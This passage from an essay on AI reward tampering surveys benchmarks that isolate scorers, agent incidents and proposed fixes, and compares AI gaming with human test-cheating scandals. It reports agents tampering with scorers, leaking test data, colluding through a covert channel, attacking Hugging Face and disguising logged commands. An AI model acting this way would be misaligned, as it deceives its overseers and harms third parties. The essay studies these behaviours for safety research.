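Hiding the tests prevents both tampering and leaks, so its effect can't be attributed to either protection alone. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) separated the two. Its agents edited code to improve a machine-learning model, for example one that sorts images or judges credit risk. An agent could dishonestly raise the reported result by changing the program that calculates it, which is reward-function tampering, or by training the model on the data set aside for testing. The second is reward gaming through a leak, because the scorer correctly measures performance on the test data but the model has already seen the answers.

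Atinafu and Cohen locked the scorer by taking the official result from a clean copy outside the agent's workspace, whatever the agent did to its own copy. They locked the data by blocking the training program from opening the test files. They tried each lock alone, both together, and neither. A scripted attack attempted both kinds of cheating in every run. Ordinary agents were free to cheat but were told only to improve the result.

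| What was locked | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Ordinary runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scorer | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each lock stopped the kind of cheating it was built for and had no effect on the other kind. Protecting the program inside a reward box therefore does not protect the information that program uses. Locking the scorer made the ordinary agents' runs about 25 to 31 percent longer. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both locks together added only about 2 percent to the run time.

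Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the evaluation program as an attempt, so the 50 percent figure may include edits that were mistakes rather than cheating. They also ran two kinds of ordinary agent in equal numbers, so the 50 percent rate for both language models could mean that one kind of agent edited the program every time and the other never did. In that case, the rate would reflect the agents' design more than a general tendency to tamper.

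Blocking one way of cheating did not visibly push agents towards another. The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data during training, even after Atinafu and Cohen had locked the scorer. In *ImpossibleBench*, making the tests read-only reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating, which would have fallen little if the model had simply switched from editing tests to writing code around them.

But the evidence from *RewardHackingAgents* comes from small models. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion adjustable weights and the version of Qwen tested has 7 billion, and both are far less capable than GPT-5. They may have left the data alone because they failed to recognize that they could use it. The logging could also miss a file that an agent opened through a separate process. More capable models do use leaks, even accidental ones. In *CausalGame* (2026), agents had to discover how a simulated world worked,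 but the interface exposed the hidden name of the scenario, which sometimes gave the answer away. The researchers noticed because some reports were suspiciously well informed. Depending on the model, the name appeared in 20 to 62 percent of reports, and stronger models generally repeated it more often.

### A scorer that has to run the agent's code

Moving the scorer to a separate machine doesn't fully isolate it from the agent, because the scorer usually has to run what the agent wrote. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs that earned full marks from an isolated scorer.

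In one run, an agent had to prove a mathematical theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. It submitted files whose settings turned off the check that makes such a proof trustworthy. The scorer rebuilt the project as instructed and accepted the result. This is reward-function tampering, carried out through the route the designers had provided for submissions. In the other run, an agent had to work out which telecom records belonged together. It found the correct groupings in a public copy of the task and submitted those. The agent left the scorer intact, but the scorer could not distinguish a copied answer from a solution.

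Zheng and colleagues collected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones, and human reviewers found cheating in 69 percent of them. The collection includes runs in which researchers had tried to provoke cheating, so this figure doesn't estimate how often agents cheat. The collection is more useful for comparing defences. Zheng and colleagues divided the possible weaknesses into seven groups and worked out which weaknesses six standard isolation measures would remove. Running the scorer in a separate environment removed most of the exposure in four groups. None of the six measures helped with scorers that award a pass when something breaks, or with tests that fail to capture the task.

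A design from November 2026 goes further by separating the machine that runs the agent's code from the one that judges the results. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, call their system SplitBench. Suppose an agent has to write a feature that picks out every second letter of a word. Grading then works as follows:

1. The agent finishes, and SplitBench copies its work into a fresh test environment.
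2. A trusted grader outside that environment sends in the input "abcdef".
3. The agent's program runs there and sends back its output.
4. The grader compares the output with "ace", which it alone knows.

The designers assume that the agent's code may take over the whole test environment. Even then, the code can't forge a pass, because the expected answer never enters that environment.

Unlike Heinisch's box, SplitBench hides only the answers and a random number chosen for each run. Everything else can be public, including the grading program, so a leak that reveals how the grader works does little harm by itself.

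Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks for SplitBench, and its scores matched those of the original scorers on 98.7 percent of ordinary attempts. They then had agents attack SplitBench with access to all the grading code but not the answers. SplitBench stopped the tampering. It rejected 75 percent of the agents' completed attempts, and none of the rest got through because of a flaw in SplitBench itself. Most of those that got through were reward gaming, which exploited weak tests in the original tasks, such as tests that a wrong program could also pass.

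The paper also reports that the original scorers accepted 230 of 429 prepared attacks, while SplitBench accepted none. That comparison favors SplitBench, because each conversion had to reject those attacks. A better reference point is an earlier study by Zeng and colleagues, who moved the scorer into a separate container but still judged the results where the agent's code ran. Houlamy and colleagues report that the strongest attacker still succeeded in 63 percent of its attempts. The tasks and attackers differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

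Even SplitBench's trusted grader has to read something that the agent produced. In one converted task, the grader set aside memory based on a number reported by the agent's program, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory. SplitBench also needs answers that someone can write down in advance, which a box that judges whether an office is clean doesn't have.

Other recent benchmarks combine several protections. *sudo L7* (2026) adds the grading criteria only after the agent has finished, checks that the grading program is unaltered and records signs of tampering. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) keeps the agent and the grader in separate containers. The agent gets scores on practice problems while it works, but the grader runs the final test once and sends nothing back. This prevents the agent from using Whitehill's method of learning the answers from scores. The design suits an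 examination better than training.

### Looking for the scorer

Most of these experiments measure whether agents reach the scorer. Agents can also cause harm while searching for it, and by 2026 there were many examples of agents going beyond their tasks. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* attributes the count to a METR report from May 2026.

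The 44 cases include invented results and escapes from test environments, so they aren't a count of reward tampering. They don't give a rate either. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where staff chose the most interesting from more than 100 successful cases of cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, and companies reported two anonymously. In none of the 44 did an agent effectively disable its monitors or erase evidence from the logs.

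A much larger incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a short code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a service they were allowed to use for installing software. One agent called this route a "covert mailbox among agents", which is close to Lampson's term.

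The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95 percent were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many had tasks they couldn't complete. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended weakness, which makes these tasks an accidental version of *ImpossibleBench*. In the earlier threshold calculations, honest work on such tasks earns $h = 0$. Unless a failed attempt to cheat is penalised, an agent that maximises its reward therefore loses nothing by trying, however small its chance of success.

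Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also examine the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. As METR understands it, an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag.

Instead, the agents organised large projects to get past a check that didn't exist. Some tried to substitute easier target programs or falsify the records of their actions, both of which would be input tampering. Others looked for ways to interfere with the grading, which would be reward-function tampering. They turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. METR concludes that this was a more important motive than stealing solutions, which The Decoder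 had given as the goal in July. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal.

In this incident, uncertainty about the scorer discouraged agents from using a cheat that would have succeeded. It also gave them a reason to investigate, because hiding a reward function makes information about it valuable. Unlike in the smaller experiments, agents that believed one route was closed turned to others.

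The attack harmed Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with the scoring. The agents found nothing there that helped them deceive the scorer, and METR saw no general method of bypassing the scorer during the period it investigated. A stronger scorer would therefore not have prevented the attack. Preventing it would have required better limits on what the agents could reach, or giving them fewer reasons to search Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

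Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others, so they did not behave quite like separate reward maximisers. Agents sometimes chose volunteers who believed they had already lost their chance of a good score, which reduces the sacrifice but doesn't explain why the volunteers agreed. METR describes the agents as generally inclined to help their peers, and an OpenAI researcher said they had some training in working together.

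The agents also made some progress in falsifying evidence. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, they disguised actions so that the record showed one command while the system ran another. METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique, but it can't rule out that it missed better disguises.

The evidence has other limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. The copies made mistakes, and METR warns that they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they studied. The transcripts came mainly from a search for agents that had used the message board, so they provide little evidence about the many thousands that had not. Most of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from their own written reasoning.

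Researchers also can't use the incident to separate the effect of a hidden scorer from the effects of impossible tasks, long running times and contact between agents. To do that, they would have to give the same agents the same tasks with the scoring rules visible. METR could not try this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack.

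## What would remove the incentive instead of guarding the box?

Locking a scorer away can keep an agent from changing its reward, but it doesn't remove the agent's reasons to try. The alternative is to change what the agent maximises, or how it learns, so that it would gain nothing from successful tampering. Heinisch proposed one such change, and later researchers have developed several more. Each removes a particular incentive under particular assumptions. Some also require things that a sealed box prevents, such as access to the reward function.

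### A utility function in place of the reward

Heinisch replaces the reward in AIXI's formula with a utility function, which the designer writes before the agent starts. The function assigns a value to every possible history of actions and observations, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected value. The agent can then learn about patterns in the world from the screen without trying to raise what it shows.

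She calls this "strictly harder" than using rewards. A designer can turn any reward system into a utility function that adds up the rewards in the history, so utility functions can do everything a reward system can. But a designer who wants more than that has to describe the valued patterns in advance, whereas Bob could look at each result and decide whether to press the button. Heinisch admits that the words "we can just define" hide the hard question of how to recognise those patterns.

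She adds that the approach is strictly safer, for the same reasons. This is true in one sense, because the sum of rewards is itself a utility function, so the best utility function must be at least as safe as the best reward. But a particular utility function may be no safer. If the designer wants diamonds in the goal area and writes a function that counts diamonds in the camera image, the agent can still raise the count by showing the camera a picture of diamonds.

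One commenter on the post raised this problem, asking how a machine with only sensory data could tell real utility from apparent utility. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a LessWrong post from December 2012, similarly objects that AIXI can optimise only its input and would hack its input channel if it had the chance. Heinisch's function has an advantage because it also considers the agent's actions. If the designer foresees that the agent might tape a picture over the lens, the function can give that history a low value even if the camera then shows a diamond.

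Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward function can prevent input tampering by rewarding the agent only while it follows that policy exactly. In their grid with fake diamonds, the function would reward an agent that takes one step up, walks right and then stops. But a designer who knows the right moves could program them directly.

### Three agents and a changing screen

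The goal itself may also change. Programmers may correct a mistake, an accident may corrupt the memory that holds the utility function, or the agent may rewrite it. Heinisch imagines a screen that can show a different utility function in each cycle, and an agent that knows which functions it will have later. She compares three designs:

- **Agent 1** pursues the goal on the screen now and plans as if it would always pursue it.
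- **Agent 2** maximises the utility it experiences in each cycle, as measured by the goal on the screen at that time.
- **Agent 3** judges everything by the goal that the screen will show at the end.

She tests them with the Simpleton Gambit, a thought experiment by Orseau and Ring. The agent can have maximal utility in every future cycle if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same default action.

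Agent 3 always accepts, because any outcome will be perfect by the final goal. Agent 2 accepts if the loss by its present goal is smaller than the gain in later cycles. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and Agent 2 expects 0.7 per cycle without the deal. If it accepts, it loses at most 0.7 in the present cycle and gains 0.3 in each later one. With three or more later cycles, it therefore accepts, no matter how bad the outcome is by its present goal.

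Agent 1 ignores the utility that its later goals will assign, so the promised utility gives it no incentive. Its choice depends on whether its present goal happens to refer to the part of memory that holds the utility function. But Agent 1 is inconsistent over time, because it plans for opportunities that it predictably won't take. A commenter illustrated this with a two-move game in which the goal changes after the first move.

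| Moves | Value under the first goal | Value under the second goal |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 plans to play A twice, so it opens with A. After the change, it prefers B, and the result is worth −1 by the first goal. An agent that foresaw the change would open with B and end up with 1.

Heinisch rejected Agent 1 for this inconsistency, and Agent 3 because it would tamper whenever it could. That left Agent 2, and she invited readers to point out its flaws. One reader replied that Agent 2 would tamper too unless it had no influence over its later goals, because it could gain by giving itself goals that are easy to satisfy. Heinisch agreed that Agent 2 would probably take the Simpleton Gambit, though this would depend heavily on how many cycles were left and how much the agent stood to gain or lose.

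Another commenter proposed a fourth agent, which expects its later goals to determine its later choices but judges the results by its current goal. This agent opens with B and refuses the Gambit. Heinisch at first thought it was the same as Agent 2. After working through the equations, she wrote that it was "not really AIXI anymore" but that she liked it.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

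Jürgen Schmidhuber had already suggested something similar for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Everitt and colleagues call his principle current-reward-function optimisation. At time $k$, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

The new agent instead maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The two agents' objectives differ only in the subscript on $\Theta$, the setting of the reward function. The ordinary agent scores each future state by the function in place at that time, so it gains by installing one that gives higher scores. The new agent scores every future state by the function it has now. It can't change that function retroactively, and any function installed later doesn't enter the sum.

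In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the original reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The ordinary agent collects two rocks and one diamond, which are worth 2 − 1 = 1 under that function. Two rocks alone are worth 2, so an agent that keeps using the original function has no reason to change the diamond setting and collect the diamond.

A later reward function can still matter indirectly, because it determines what the agent will do later. The designer can handle this by building either a protecting agent or an indifferent one. A protecting agent (the commenter's fourth agent) takes this effect into account, so it tries to keep its present function in place to make its future actions serve its present goal. An indifferent agent (Heinisch's Agent 1) plans as if its present function would guide all its future actions, whether or not that function will change.

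Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent of each kind does on the grid:

| Agent | What it does about the reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Changes both settings to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Protecting | Avoids the user and the settings | Rocks |
| Indifferent | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings | Diamonds |

The protecting agent doesn't inflate its reward, but it prevents the user from correcting the mistake. The indifferent agent accepts the correction because it has the same inconsistency that led Heinisch to reject Agent 1. However, it may waste effort by bringing rocks to the goal area and then having to remove them to make room for diamonds.

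The indifferent agent's success also depends on the layout of the grid. The user stands in its path, so it receives the correction by not making a detour. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and might collect rocks forever.

The results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world, not the reward functions the agent will have later. For agents that protect their reward function, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the function contains no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, such an agent might change the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

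An AI that judges outcomes by its current goal could still gain by adopting a new one if others can see its goal and respond to it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an advanced AI might change a partly visible utility function to help it cooperate, bargain, make threats or resist blackmail. For example, a company might be more willing to trade with an AI that visibly cares about keeping promises.

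Everitt and colleagues do not recommend one design for every case. A protecting agent guards its reward function against accidents, while an indifferent agent lets people change it. They also cite analyses suggesting that the choice of learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent results, even if nobody intends it. Some variants of the SARSA algorithm seem to produce protecting agents, and Q-learning seems to produce indifferent ones.

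This approach fits badly with a hidden reward box. The agent has to judge imagined futures by applying its present reward function to states that haven't occurred, but the box only gives it a number for states that have occurred. The designer would have to give the agent a copy of the function or let it learn an approximation from past rewards. An agent that learns from rewards faces Cohen's ambiguity again, because the same rewards fit both "diamonds are good" and "a high number on the display is good".

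### Learning what the user wants

Another solution treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact about the user. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward and uses what the user says or does as evidence about it. Faking this evidence would be pointless because it wouldn't change what the user wants. On the grid, an agent that knows it can trust the user's correction has a reason to seek the user out, unlike the indifferent agent. It goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds.

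The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's behaviour relates to that reward. The designer has to specify this relationship, and a mistake could make the agent misread the evidence or ignore a valid correction. The incentive to gather more evidence can also be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences.

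They also describe an agent that estimates which reward function it would have received if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then maximises that function in the real world. Manipulating the user gains it nothing, because the manipulation doesn't happen in the imagined case. The designer no longer has to specify how the user's behaviour reveals their wishes, but the agent must be able to predict what would have happened. It may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined case. Both kinds of learning can take a lot of computing power.

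### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

A fixed reward function doesn't prevent input tampering, because the agent can still earn a high score by putting a picture over the camera lens. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes basing the agent's utility on its model of the world instead of its observations.

He explains the idea with his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and judges from this mental picture that they are reasonably happy. Since he cares about the dogs and not about his view of them, he wants to avoid delusions that would make the picture less accurate. Watching a film doesn't fool him, because he knows it is make-believe.

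Hibbard's agent first finds the model $q$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations, while favouring simpler models. Then it calculates

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of the model's hidden states, such as where the diamonds have been. $P(z\mid h,q)$ is the probability of that history under the model, and $u_q(h,z)$ is how good the history would be.

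Suppose a diamond in the goal area is worth 1, and its absence is worth 0. If the agent pushes a diamond towards the goal and its model assigns a 90 percent chance that the diamond is there, the utility is 0.9. If the agent instead tapes a picture of a diamond over the camera lens, the camera shows a perfect diamond. But the model includes the agent's own actions, so it may assign only a 5 percent chance that a real diamond is there, and the utility is 0.05.

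The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests including descriptions, such as text or images, of the things that matter, so the agent can later match them to parts of the model. If the agent finds no match, it fails or keeps searching. He demonstrates the approach with two simple examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

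Everitt and colleagues analyse a version in which the reward function reads the agent's beliefs directly, and find two further requirements. First, the agent's observations must at least sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, because otherwise it has no reason to keep track of this in its beliefs. Second, the way the agent encodes its beliefs must stay the same. One model might store 90 percent confidence in a diamond as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from the first to the second, the same reward function would start to reward the opposite. An indifferent agent has no incentive to make this switch, though further training could still cause it.

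One objection is that the reward function may measure the agent's beliefs incorrectly. In a neural network, those beliefs are spread over thousands of unlabelled numbers. If the reward function scores some unusual pattern in them as certainty about diamonds, the agent can earn reward by producing that pattern. Everitt and colleagues accept that the agent could game the function this way, but reply that its beliefs have a stable relation to the world as long as it doesn't tamper with its own model, so people could in principle learn to read them.

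### Reading a network that knows about the diamond

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center addressed this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI that controls a vault with a diamond in it. A camera films the diamond, and a network predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan. If a thief replaced the diamond with a picture, the footage would look normal. But the network might need to represent the theft to make its predictions, and the designer wants to extract that information.

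The natural approach is to train a second program, called a reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers for cases they understand. The reporter could learn to translate the network's internal information about the diamond into an answer, but it could also learn to predict what a person watching the camera would say. Both methods give the right answers in training, but they give different answers when a theft fools the camera, which is when the designer most needs the truth. This resembles the ambiguity between the box and the camera in Cohen's argument, except that the problem can arise even if the reporter has no goals.

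*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, tested a more limited version experimentally. They built four sets of text-based examples, including one about diamonds in a vault. Each example has several measurements meant to show whether some outcome has occurred. All of them can indicate success either because the outcome occurred or because of tampering. A detector has to tell these cases apart, but it learns from correct labels only on easier examples, in which tampering hasn't falsified every measurement.

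The best techniques beat simple methods on most of the four sets, but their detection wasn't perfect and the networks were small. The results show that a network's internals can help detect tampering, but they don't justify giving a powerful agent a reward that depends on such a detector. The agent would have a reason to look for cases the detector misses, whereas the examples in the experiment were fixed in advance.

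A related line of research, mechanistic anomaly detection, checks whether a network predicts a diamond on the camera for the same internal reasons as in trusted cases. The aim is to avoid having to translate the network's beliefs. If a picture covers the lens, the reasons should differ even if the image is the same. The hard part is deciding which differences matter, since an honest but unfamiliar plan may also look unusual.

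### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

Designers can also break the link between tampering and reward by changing how the agent learns. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the agent can tamper with its feedback, and arranges training so that the corrupted feedback doesn't reinforce the tampering.

The first step is to replace reward with approval, a score for how good an action is given its long-term consequences. The agent can then choose the action with the highest approval at each step, without adding up later scores. But ordinary training on approval still encourages tampering, because if an action corrupts the feedback, the corrupted score counts in favour of that same action.

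One remedy would be to have a person score each action before the agent carries it out, so that the action couldn't affect its own score. But the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy $\pi$. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks for approval of the other, $k$. The update to the network's weights $w$ is

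$$w\;\leftarrow\;w+\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(k\mid s)$$

This is the ordinary training rule, except that it applies the possibly corrupted approval $\tilde d$ to $k$. The tampering action gets no credit for the result unless the agent also happened to ask about it.

Suppose the agent can either work, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the score for that step. At first, it chooses each action half the time. Under ordinary training, working scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10, so the agent learns to press the button. Under decoupled approval, the button adds 10 in half of all steps, whichever action the agent asks about. The average score is then 6 for working and 5 for pressing the button, so working is still ahead by 1, as it would be without tampering.

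Uesato and colleagues prove this in general for corruption that adds the same amount to the score regardless of the question. The added amount then cancels out of the update on average. The person or program giving approval doesn't have to recognise tampering.

But an agent that reprogrammed a reward box could do more than add a constant. Suppose the altered box gives 10 to questions about pressing the button and 0 to questions about working. If the agent still does each half the time, the average score is 5 for pressing the button and 0.5 for working, so the agent learns to tamper. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic kinds of corruption. No method can learn from arbitrarily corrupted scores, since the agent might, for example, replace every score with the same number.

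They tested the method in *REALab*, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. It has no protected channel for feedback. The feedback is the distance, in one direction, between two blocks on the floor, so the agent can change it by pushing or carrying a block. In one task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 sits behind a locked door that the agent can open by standing on a sensor.

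The agents behaved very differently depending on their feedback:

- An agent trained on ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.
- An agent trained to imitate a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone, though it did somewhat worse than the demonstrator.
- An agent trained on advice about the long-term value of each action mostly collected apples. But when an apple brought it right next to a block, it picked up the block and carried it off.
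- Agents trained with decoupled approval avoided tampering and still performed well.

In these experiments, a program with a good strategy stood in for the human who gives approval. Real people would have to judge the long-term effects of each action themselves, which may be very difficult in the kind of work where they most want an AI's help. And if people approve of a bad action because they misunderstand it, an agent trained with decoupling will still learn to take it.

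### Shortening the agent's horizon

An agent that maximizes reward over only a few steps has less to gain from an attack that takes time to prepare. If honest work earns 0.7 per step and an attempt takes ten steps, as in the earlier calculations, even an attack that is certain to succeed earns less than honest work in an episode of 33 steps or fewer, provided the agent gives no weight to later reward.

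Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter combined a short horizon with a sealed room in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). A human operator sits in the room with the agent's computer, reads its output and enters its rewards. The operator can leave only by opening a door, which ends the episode. The agent maximises only the present episode's reward, and anything it causes outside the room happens too late to affect that reward. It therefore has no reason to seek power outside the room, even if it could persuade the operator to help after leaving.

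Cohen and his co-authors prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human who sometimes chooses actions for it, and that it very probably ends up with no incentive to influence the outside world. The proof needs a further assumption, because the agent might come to use a mistaken model of the world in which its reward depends on outside events. The agent is designed to favour models that need little memory, and the proof assumes that the mistaken models need more memory than an accurate one.

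Unlike a reward box, this design isolates the operator along with the agent. It limits the agent to work that one person can judge in one episode, and the idealised version needs far too much computing power to build. The room has to be completely sealed, so side channels matter here too. The agent can still deceive or threaten the operator during the episode, as AIXI could with Bob. But it no longer has an incentive to secure its reward for years by taking control of things outside the room.

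*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", shortens the horizon further. It trains the agent to maximize only its score for the current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. If an action brings more reward later through a trick that the overseer didn't foresee, training gives the action no credit for it.

In the Camera Dropbox grid, covering the camera brings no reward at that step, and the overseer doesn't approve of it. Under MONA, the agent therefore pushes one block into the hole, as intended. MONA also worked with language models. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, because passing them later rewarded that choice. MONA removed this reward. In a task about loan applications, it kept a model from learning to secretly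 pass information from one step to the next.

The overseer doesn't have to detect these tricks or know that they are possible. But the agent also loses good long-term plans whose value the overseer can't see. A move that looks pointless to the overseer but wins the game fifty steps later would get no credit. This loss shrinks as the overseer gets better at looking ahead.

MONA also doesn't prevent tampering that raises the score within a single step. Like a MONA agent, the advice-trained agent in REALab chose each action for its immediate score, which took long-term effects into account. It ignored distant blocks because walking to them brought no immediate gain, but it seized one within reach. An agent that can tamper within one step therefore also needs either to have each action scored before it carries it out, or decoupled approval, which works if the tampering affects all scores equally.

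## Is the agent to blame for gaming the box?

Heinisch's remark about blame can be set out as a short argument:

1. People routinely game the systems that reward them.
2. We seldom blame them for it.
3. So we should not blame an agent that games its reward box.

The first premise is largely true. The second is true of some kinds of gaming, but not of the kind most like reprogramming a box.

### Teachers, hospitals and targets

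In the 1990s, Chicago's public schools gave nearly all elementary pupils a standardised test every year. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, tried to estimate how often teachers or administrators altered the answer sheets. They had every answer given by pupils in grades 3 to 7 from 1993 to 2000, but not the sheets themselves, so they couldn't look for erasures. They looked for two signs of tampering in each classroom. One was a large jump in scores followed by a very small gain or a fall the next year. The other was an odd pattern of answers, such as the same block of answers on many pupils' sheets.

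Either sign can appear by chance. But if the two are unrelated in honest classrooms, few classrooms should show both. In the simplest version of Jacob and Levitt's model, the number of cheating classrooms is at least

$$N_{\text{both}}-N\,S\,A$$

Here $N$ is the number of classrooms, $N_{\text{both}}$ is the number that show both signs, and $S$ and $A$ are the shares of honest classrooms that show each sign. Suppose there are 1,000 classrooms and each sign appears in 5 percent of honest ones. Chance alone would produce both signs in 2.5 classrooms. If 40 classrooms show both, about 37 need another explanation.

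Jacob and Levitt found cheating in about 200 classrooms a year, or 4 to 5 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because their method misses teachers who give pupils extra time and many who take a little care when altering answer sheets. Pupils in the suspicious classrooms lost most of their gains the next year, while pupils with large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept most of theirs.

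Cheating also depended on incentives. From 1996, Chicago put schools with low reading scores on probation and required pupils in some grades to reach a minimum score before moving up. Cheating then rose sharply in classrooms with many low-achieving pupils, but not in others. It was rarer where it was harder, as in mixed-grade classrooms where pupils sat two different exams at once.

English health care shows a wider range of tricks. From 2001, the government published star ratings for the trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services. A bad rating could cost managers their jobs. Reported performance improved dramatically, but *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) presents evidence that some of the improvement came from gaming. Family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair that, as a result,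 many patients could no longer book further ahead than that. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, so some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. Patients also had to get a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, so some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

Other trusts changed the figures. Ambulances had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found signs in a third of ambulance trusts that staff had "corrected" response times to fall under the limit. Accurately recorded response times tail off gradually after the most common values, but the corrected ones spiked at eight minutes. The National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of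 these adjustments were deliberate, but in other cases junior staff had followed an established procedure that was wrong.

Bevan and Hood cite studies in which between 7 and 33 percent of organisations gamed their targets. They warn that nobody audited the figures systematically, so the true extent of gaming is unknown.

These cases support Heinisch's prediction that a capable agent would interfere with its box. Teachers and hospital managers usually care about their pupils and patients and fear disgrace, yet a minority still falsified records when the stakes rose. A pure reward maximiser has no such attachments, and punishment would deter it only by reducing its reward.

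### Loopholes and false records

The Atlanta school cheating scandal shows how people judge those who falsify a score. In 2009, teachers and principals there erased pupils' wrong answers on state tests and filled in the right ones. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *WHO WAS SENTENCED* reports that they probably changed the answers of 7,064 pupils. According to The Albany Herald's *Eleven former Atlanta public school educators guilty in test-cheating case*, state investigators found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and attributed much of it to pressure to meet targets.

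The pressure did not legally excuse the educators. Prosecutors charged 35 of them, relying mainly on a racketeering law normally used against organised crime. As The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports, 21 pleaded guilty, two died before trial, and a jury convicted 11 of the remaining 12. The judge called the scandal "the sickest thing that's ever happened in this town" (Mitchell, 2015, *Stiff Sentences for Convicted Atlanta Educators Shock Many*). He sentenced three regional directors to seven years in prison each, which he later cut to three years. The last five defendants avoided prison after they apologised publicly and gave up their appeals.

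Many people thought the educators' punishment was too harsh. In *Convicted Atlanta Educators Draw Empathy, Condemnation* (Mitchell, 2015), the head of an association of Georgia school leaders pointed out that nobody had suffered physical harm and that the educators had returned all the money. The president of a national teachers' union objected to sending them to jail in handcuffs, but she also said that cheating "should never be condoned". The dispute was mostly about how much to punish the educators, not whether they had done wrong.

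Few people would want to prosecute a manager for counting a trolley as a bed. The manager exploits a badly written rule, and anyone who walks down the hallway can see what the hospital has done. A teacher who changes answer sheets misrepresents what pupils know and hides the evidence that would let others notice. People condemn the teacher in large part for this deception.

The distinction doesn't settle every case, because exploiting a loophole can do more harm than lying. At one major hospital, staff met a waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Bevan and Hood report that at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The staff didn't have to falsify any records, but someone still seems to be to blame.

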